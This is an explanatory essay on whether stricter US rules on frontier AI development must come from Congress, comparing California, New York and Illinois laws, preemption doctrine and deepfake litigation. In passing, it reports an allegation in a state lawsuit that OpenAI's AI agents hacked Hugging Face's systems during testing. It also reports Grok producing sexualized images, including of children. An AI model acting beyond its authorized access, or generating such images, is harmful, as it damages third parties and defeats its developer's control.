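# Does stricter regulation of AI development in the United States depend on Congress?

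## The claim and the terms it uses

The federal government and the states share the power to regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. Many existing rules concern how people use AI, for example to make faked election videos or sexual images of real people. A smaller and newer body of law concerns how companies build it. That law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and addresses the danger that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, commit a serious cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control.

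As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI safety. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier developers, and California legislators introduced much stricter bills on December 7. A bipartisan draft in the House, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state rules on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

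Many people conclude from this record that strict rules on AI development have to come from Washington. As an argument, the claim runs:

1. States have confined themselves to making AI companies disclose things and to banning particular harms.
2. They have done so because they cannot do more.
3. Congress can.
4. So stricter rules on AI development depend on Congress.

Plenty of evidence makes premise 1 plausible. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* describes states moving ahead of Congress on AI-generated content. California requires developers of generative models to attach disclosure data to the media their models produce, but this requirement does not regulate how the models are designed.

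The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a financial stake in AI companies, argues in its policy newsletter that states should police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud, while Congress governs the national market. It objects to state laws "aimed at how AI models are built". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, because the industry is national and the federal government is building unusual expertise in it. But it thought a sweeping ban on state laws was probably unnecessary for now, and saw value in letting states experiment with transparency rules. Thinking that Congress ought to act is therefore compatible with thinking that states can act too.

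The dispute over "stricter" regulation is about binding safety rules that apply during development. A binding safety rule requires a company to meet a safety standard, or to stop or change an activity, whatever it has disclosed. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish or report something but leaves it free to decide how safe to be. A development-stage rule applies while a company is training a model, testing it or using it internally, before the public can use it. These categories overlap, since a duty to report internal test results is both a disclosure rule and a development-stage rule.

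### Three meanings of "cannot"

States may lack the legal power to impose stricter rules on AI development because the Constitution or a federal statute forbids it. They may have the power but lack the practical means, such as engineers who can judge a safety test, access to a company's internal information, or a way to enforce rules against a developer that trains its models elsewhere. Or they may have both and choose not to use them.

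The evidence that would refute premise 2 depends on what the premise means. A court decision upholding a binding state rule would be strong evidence that states have the legal power to regulate, but it would not help a state with no staff able to read a model evaluation. A lack of will can disappear in one legislative session. In *RTFB*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a California bill to limit the computing that developers devote to AI research, adding that he would not have endorsed anything like it a year earlier. He no longer finds calls to wait for a federal bill credible.

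In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Brookings, Newsom said at the time that he believed the state should adopt safety standards, but not the ones in the bill. The veto does not prove that the courts would have upheld the bill. But because Newsom chose to block it, the absence of such a law in 2024 is not evidence that California lacked the power to make one.

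Premise 3 is ambiguous in the same way. Congress has ample legal power to regulate AI, for reasons given below, but its willingness to do so is in doubt. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise on rules that balance safety and innovation. Both premises have to use "can" in the same sense, because the conclusion does not follow if "cannot" means "will not" for the states and "can" means "has the legal power" for Congress.

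The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that only Congress and the state legislatures could regulate AI more strictly. Courts can apply general law, meaning law that binds every business, such as consumer protection and negligence law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over claims that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing, which White reports led its AI agents to hack the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The president might also be able to regulate AI more strictly.

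### How the Constitution divides the authority

A state may regulate anything that the Constitution does not forbid it to regulate. In the lead opinion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a case about federal health insurance law, the Supreme Court explained that state governments "do not need constitutional authorization to act". Lawyers call this general authority to protect health, safety and welfare the police power. Congress lacks it, so every federal statute must rest on a power that the Constitution grants. The Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states or to the people.

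Among Congress's powers, the power to regulate interstate commerce matters most for AI. The courts once read it narrowly. The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) recounts that in 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against shipping the products of child labor between states, reasoning that Congress had invaded a local matter. The Court overruled that decision in 1941, in *United States v. Darby*, and came to generally uphold federal economic regulation. Premise 3 is sound in the legal sense, because frontier developers sell access to their models nationwide, and a federal rule on how they train and test those models would fit comfortably within the modern reading.

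When valid federal and state laws conflict, the federal law prevails under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two main types. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation specifies which state laws it displaces, and implied when a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

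Implied preemption can bar states from regulating a field at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones, if federal regulation is pervasive enough or the federal interest is dominant enough. Nuclear safety is such a field. More often, the question is whether a state law conflicts with federal law. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade selling those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, so the state law would be preempted. A state law is also preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, the Court sometimes presumes that Congress did not mean to displace state law, though it applies this presumption unevenly. Implied preemption requires a federal law, and Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety statute that could displace state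 laws.

If Congress regulates AI, the effect on stricter regulation will depend largely on whether the statute sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that leaves states free to be stricter, while a ceiling bars them from being stricter. Two lawsuits involving the same federal car safety law show how hard it can be to tell which one Congress has set. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, partly to hold down costs and partly to help the public gradually accept airbags. The Supreme Court held that the state claim would defeat that plan, which made the federal law a ceiling for airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the federal rule again gave manufacturers a choice, this time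 between types of rear seatbelt. The Court let the state claim proceed because preserving that choice had not been an important aim of the regulators, so the law remained a floor for seatbelts.

Congress might also bar states from regulating AI development without setting federal rules. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute that overrides state law must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors, since Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that these requirements do not oblige Congress to replace the state rules it removes. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, interpreted the recommendation as a preference for banning such state rules while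 declining to act federally.

State rules therefore depend on Congress in the weak sense that Congress can override them, which nobody disputes. The claim in the numbered argument is the stronger one that strict regulation cannot happen until Congress acts.

Some supporters of the claim believe that the Constitution itself restricts the states. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier argued that the federal government alone is responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability, and that federal silence on such a matter does not permit states to step in. This is hard to reconcile with *NFIB v. Sebelius*, under which states need no permission to act. The argument must therefore rest on a specific constitutional limit. The obvious candidate is the dormant Commerce Clause, the court doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate trade even when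 Congress has not acted.

A president cannot fill the gap just by signing an order. An executive order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). A statute doesn't depend on the president's authority and stays in force when the administration changes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Sehgal, in *AI Executive Order Presentation* (2026), told Vermont legislators that courts can review whether an order is a constitutional use of authority. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), concluded that the state laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. A more recent order addresses frontier safety, but only through a voluntary standard, according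 to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

### One model, from training to release

A company building a new frontier model begins with training, in which large numbers of chips adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Several statutes identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law also covers a company that has started a training run it intends to take past that threshold, so it can apply to a developer before a finished model exists.

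Next the company tests the model internally for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. It may then use the model internally, to write code or help with AI research, before releasing it to the public. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it lets an outside party use, copy or alter it, or build it into other software. Giving an outside evaluator access for testing does not count as deployment.

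Most products can reasonably be regulated from the point of sale, because they harm few people before then. A frontier model can do damage before release, so a rule that begins at release comes too late. Thieves can steal the model's weights while it is still in development, and Bonta's lawsuit concerns harm that allegedly began during testing. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, would also occur during internal use.

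Five kinds of rule can apply during AI development. The examples below come from SB 53 and two pending California bills, AB 1 and SB 27.

| Kind of rule | What the company must do | When it can apply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report something | Any stage, often at release | SB 53: a transparency report no later than release, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
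| Audit | Let an outsider check whether it follows its own safety framework or the law | Any stage | AB 1: evaluators whom the state assigns to large developers |
| Required testing | Assess the model for specified dangers | Before internal use or before release | AB 1: a catastrophic risk assessment at both points |
| Safety standard | Stay within a limit, or meet a minimum, that the government sets | Any stage | SB 27: a minimum share of computing for reducing risk |
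| Power to stop | Obey an order to suspend an activity | Any stage, including training | AB 1: emergency orders to suspend training, use or release |

These rules have different effects, and a company can face one without the others. If only testing is required, a developer could get an alarming result and carry on, unless a standard fixes which results are unacceptable or an official has the power to step in. An audit against the company's own framework is only as demanding as the framework. AB 1's embedded evaluators would go further than an ordinary third-party audit because they would work inside the developer with continuing access. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, presents it on her page *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) as adding "substantive requirements, embedded evaluators, and regulatory enforcement powers" to the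 transparency that SB 53 already requires.

### A duty to publish a plan and then follow it

SB 53 is harder to classify than that description suggests. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Publishing the framework would be ordinary disclosure, but the developer must also "write, implement, comply with" it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not follow it.

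A developer might promise in its framework not to use a new model extensively inside the company until outside experts have tested whether it can help someone make a pathogen. If its engineers start that use a week early, the company breaks California law through its conduct, even if every document it published was complete and accurate when it appeared. But the act did not require that particular promise. The company could have made a weaker one, and it may still weaken this one for the future if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

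Companies are legally bound to follow their safety plans, but they largely decide what those plans require. Legislative staff saw the measure as mild. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans, and in September it called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of the revenue of even the smallest company that can incur it. Because the state can enforce what a company promises, a cautious lawyer will want to keep those promises vague.

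Still, the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, according to the act's findings, and SB 53 made such commitments legally binding. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Premise 1 is therefore wrong if taken literally, because California can already fine a developer for what it does during testing and internal use, as well as for what it fails to publish. SB 53 is compatible only with a narrower premise, that states have not themselves decided how safe a frontier model must be.

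## State laws against particular harms

Courts have struck down or suspended several state bans on particular harms from AI. Premise 1 assumes that states can impose such bans, and even supporters of congressional control over AI development, such as Andreessen Horowitz, usually leave harmful uses to the states. The clearest evidence of legal limits on these bans comes from laws against election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of candidates) and a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of real people.

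### Election deepfakes

Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019. As of its last update on October 21, 2026, the *Tracker* from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, listed 33 states that had enacted such laws. A court struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025, which leaves 31.

Most state laws on election deepfakes let a campaign use one if a label discloses the manipulation. Colorado requires the file's metadata to identify the AI tool and the time of creation. Other laws ban deceptive deepfakes near an election. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that time-limited laws usually cover the 90 days before a vote, and that four states, including Minnesota and Texas, ban deceptive deepfakes even with a label. Neither the labeling rules nor the bans control how a company builds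 the model that made the deepfake.

The main test of these laws so far is *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to two California statutes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video, labeled as parody, in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. That September California enacted AB 2655, which required social media platforms to block election deepfakes, and AB 2839, which banned distributing them in the 120 days before an election. Kohls sued the day Governor Newsom signed the bills, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents him. The social media company X Corp. and the satire site Babylon Bee later joined the challenge. Judge John Mendez struck down both statutes in August 2025, for different reasons.

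AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for most content their users post, and it expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. On August 5, Mendez ruled from the bench that no part of AB 2655 could survive, as the Daily Journal reported in *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Later that month he permanently barred the state from enforcing the law, without deciding whether it also violated the First Amendment.

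In this case the state did depend on Congress, since only Congress can amend Section 230. But Section 230 is less of an obstacle to rules on AI development. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is unsettled whether it also protects a company from liability for what its own model generates. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would not treat the developer as a publisher.

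Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down under the First Amendment on August 29, 2025. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but wrote that the challenges of digital content "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", according to The Washington Times (2025). A federal law with the same defect would also be unconstitutional, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. The ruling therefore does not support the view that Congress can succeed where states fail.

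A district court's decision does not bind other judges, and states have kept passing laws. California enacted another election-deepfake law, AB 502, in September 2026.

Minnesota's election-deepfake law has lasted longer, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The 2023 statute made it a crime to spread a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In 2024, legislators lengthened that period and required state or local candidates who break the law to forfeit the nomination or office. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label.

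On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, declined to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The court held that Kohls lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, because a reasonable person would not believe a video labeled as parody, so the statute did not cover it. Franson had standing but had waited sixteen months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for. The court left the constitutional question to the district court.

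X Corp. has also failed so far to defeat the Minnesota law. It argued that Section 230 preempts the law, but a district judge found that X lacked standing to make that argument. The law punishes only people who intend to harm a candidate or sway an election, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X had offered no evidence that it shares deepfakes for such reasons. X has since amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The law remains in force because its opponents sued too late or could not show that it threatened them, so a better-prepared challenger could still defeat it.

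### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban "nudification" technology outright. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users nudify an image, which means altering or generating a picture so that it realistically shows an intimate body part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

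The ban had unusually broad support. Only one legislator voted against it, and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which often opposes limits on speech, backed it. Three women testified that a man they knew had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. Legislators also received an estimate that Grok, an AI tool made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced 3 million realistic sexualized images on a prominent social media site in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

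xAI sued the state on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. The company objects that the law has no safe harbor for businesses that try in good faith to prevent these images, and that it applies even when the person depicted consents, according to Fortune (2026). xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, which assumes the maximum penalty for every image.

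Judge Donovan Frank denied a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, gives his main reasons. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it did not face urgent harm, and it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. Frank also found that the public interest strongly favored the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional argument. In his September ruling he called the constitutional issues "complex", as MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

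On September 9 Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal. The Eighth Circuit suspended it on October 2, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law during an appeal, so the order suggests that Minnesota could lose. This is only weak evidence, because the judges may have disagreed with Frank only about the harm to xAI.

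### Whether the ban regulates design

The constitutional dispute is over whether Minnesota is regulating speech or the features of a product. xAI argues that the law is "content-based", meaning that it restricts expression because of what the expression conveys. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates conduct, namely "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature". It cites decisions that treated code for 3D-printing guns and tools for breaking copyright locks as functional rather than expressive.

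xAI has a strong point here, because nobody can tell whether an image breaks the law without looking at what it shows. The state's own examples also make the ban look broad. By its account, the law covers an image that shows a fully clothed person wearing only a Speedo. It says that a satirical picture of a shirtless politician is acceptable if the creator avoids automatic tools, although it adds that parody too unrealistic to fool anyone is exempt anyway.

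Minnesota's best reply is that xAI has challenged the whole law rather than one use of it. To win, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Many of the images at issue, including sexual images of real children and obscene material, have no constitutional protection.

Minnesota defends the law as a rule about product features, which comes close to describing it as a rule about design. The law is a binding safety rule, since disclosure does not excuse a violation. But it does not regulate development. A company does not break it by training or testing a model that can nudify photos, and the duty begins when the company offers the tool to users.

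The way xAI complied suggests that the law has so far had a modest effect on design. According to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added location-based controls, and reported that its moderation of image-editing requests from the state rose by more than 10%. A company can make all these changes in the software around a model, without retraining the model.

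For other developers, a ban like this could affect training. There is no safe harbor, so every image that gets past a filter can bring a penalty. A company whose filters failed often enough would have to weaken the model's ability to make such images, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download would face the most pressure. The statute covers downloads, and these developers cannot filter requests or check locations once a user runs the model on a private computer. Unless the exemption for skilled users applied, they might have to remove the ability before release or keep the model out of Minnesota.

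Andreessen Horowitz's distinction between policing harmful uses and regulating how companies build models is hard to maintain, because a state law against one harmful use can still give developers reason to change what their models can do.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress legislated against the same harm in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required online platforms to remove such images when a victim reports them. States were already active in this area, and 48 now have laws against sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026). Texas and California also have laws aimed at the operators of nudification services.

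The federal act deals mainly with publishing the image, while Minnesota's ban aims to stop people from making it. The Justice Department pointed to this difference in August, when it told the court that the state law reaches further than federal law. It took no position on whether the judge should block the ban, as The Next Web reported in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

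AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's case, so the company does not appear to be arguing that the act preempts Minnesota's law. Its lawyers instead cite the act as proof that a less restrictive solution exists. If strict scrutiny applies, that argument could defeat the state law even though Congress never preempted it. A federal statute that sets a floor can therefore make a stricter state law harder to defend, at least where the state law restricts speech.

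Minnesota answers that removal helps only after someone has found the image, and that the harm begins when a user creates it. It notes that xAI reports having made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, while other state and federal laws were in force. This is good evidence that those laws had not stopped the abuse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the platforms' duty to remove images, because that duty had applied for only about two months when xAI sued.

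xAI concedes that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in prohibiting people from spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. Even so, the state could enforce its ban for only two months before the Eighth Circuit suspended it. A narrow aim does not by itself make a state law legally safe. Deepfake laws target particular harms, but they do so by restricting pictures and recordings, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than most business conduct. A broader rule on how a company secures its models could turn out to be easier to defend.

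## State laws on frontier developers, from SB 1047 to the Illinois audits

Legislators in California and New York have passed broader rules of this kind, including bans on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed California's ban in 2024, and New York replaced its own within months of Governor Kathy Hochul signing it in December 2025. The current frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are milder versions of those bills, although Illinois has restored one of the dropped requirements, a yearly outside audit.

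### SB 1047 and the duty of care

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the bill's page on Kris Yotam's wiki. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and the most expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

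The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as both houses approved it, would have imposed several duties on a developer before it trained a model. The developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by highly capable attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to adopt a written safety protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check, that described its tests for critical harm and the conditions in which it would shut down. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

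Once the model existed, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm before using it for anything except training and evaluation. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could neither use the model nor release it. The ban covered internal use, so a company that found its new model dangerous could not have used it to write the company's own software.

SB 1047 required "reasonable care", the standard that courts apply in negligence cases, and did not set a passing score on any test. It listed factors for a court to weigh, such as whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. A judge would have decided whether the precautions were good enough, whereas under SB 53 a judge decides only whether the company followed its own framework.

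The attorney general would have enforced these duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The attorney general could also have sought damages, and could have asked for an injunction against any violation, so a court could have stopped a dangerous release before it hurt anyone.

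### Newsom's reasons

The technology industry worked to defeat the bill. Fortune (2024) named Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own startup, as a vocal opponent who had written that the bill would harm American innovation. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design. He argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

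Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that California might need to regulate AI without waiting for Congress. He rejected the view that the state has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener would have supported a federal law, but thought the state had a responsibility to lead while Congress moved slowly.

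A veto message is a public justification, and it may leave out what a governor's lawyers advised or what companies said in private. But a lack of legal power would have been a convenient reason, since it would have let Newsom reject the bill without siding with the industry on its merits. Instead, he made a point of saying that the state did have the power.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics, with Li among its leaders, to propose a different approach. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement its recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin (2025).

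SB 53 has no requirements that apply before training begins, no shutdown requirement, no ban on using or releasing a dangerous model, no outside audit, and no rules for computing clusters. Wiener, who wrote both bills, left these duties out of SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047, which had included them. He kept the safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

The required safety plan also changed. SB 1047's protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, whereas an SB 53 framework describes the approach the company has chosen. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the idea of due care appears only in the legislature's findings, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding. The legislature wrote there that "collective safety will depend in part" on due care.

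The new law, SB 53, did little to answer Newsom's first two objections. It still selects models by training compute and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, so small and specialized models remain outside it. Its duties also don't depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk setting. A defender of the governor could fairly reply that a crude threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish than when it triggers strict standards, but this implies that the strictness of SB 1047's duties troubled Newsom more than the way it selected models.

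In his signing statement, Newsom again justified state action by pointing to the lack of a federal law. He presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

### New York passes a ban and replaces it

When Newsom signed SB 53, Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York bill went much further than SB 53, although both required companies to publish similar information and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that the California law mirrored the New York bill.

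As the legislature passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by an unconventional weapon or by certain criminal conduct by an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Unlike SB 1047, the bill imposed no requirements before training began.

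Its definition of "deploy" was unusually broad because it included the company's own use of the model. It exempted evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models", but exempted training and developing only "the frontier model". A court could well have concluded, then, that using one model to build its successor counted as deployment. The ban would then have covered recursive self-improvement inside a company if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

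The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, along with court orders to stop violations. MultiState predicted that the industry would lobby Hochul as heavily as it had lobbied against SB 1047.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Legislative leaders had already agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article. The change was complete by April 2026, and a law firm's analysis listed by AI Law Wiki describes it as bringing New York closer to California's law. It removed the enacted ban on unreasonably dangerous models without a court having ruled on whether the state had the power to impose it.

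Several other provisions went at the same time:

- The duty to put safeguards in place that prevent unreasonable risk gave way to a duty to describe, and then follow, the company's own approach to mitigation.
- "Deploy" no longer includes the company's own use.
- The bill had covered smaller models produced by knowledge distillation, a technique in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act does not mention them.
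- The theft of a model's weights had been reportable whenever it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Now it is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and the act no longer provides for injunctions.

The rewrite also added some duties. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not whether the model is safe.

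### What the Illinois auditors check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. He, too, said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a federal law, though they "ought to be passing similar legislation," the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law largely follows the California and New York template. Its main addition is the audit, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent in either of the other two laws.

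From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on company premises and take no copies.

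The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the audit's scope as "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover them.

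The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing any model that breaks into a simulated power company's network in at least half of its attempts. The company's new model succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the company releases it. The auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and followed its own rule, but would not judge whether 40% is too dangerous. If the model had succeeded in 60% of its attempts and the company had released it anyway, the auditor would have to report that the company broke its rule.

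So the audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, and it tests safety only as far as that framework does. It can still help with enforcement. All three state laws punish a large developer that breaks its own framework, but an attorney general has little chance of discovering a breach from outside. Under the Illinois law, an auditor with access to internal records looks for breaches every year. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report, and must send the redacted copy to the state.

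SB 1047 described its audit in almost the same words, as an audit of compliance with "this section", but that section contained the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonable risk. An auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the safeguards were adequate, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted report. Illinois revived the audit but left out the standards that would have made it a check on safety. If Illinois later added such standards to the same section, the audit would cover them automatically.

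### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describe the company's approach, and follow it | Describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk topic, and follow it | Describe the company's approach, and follow it |
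| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
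| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

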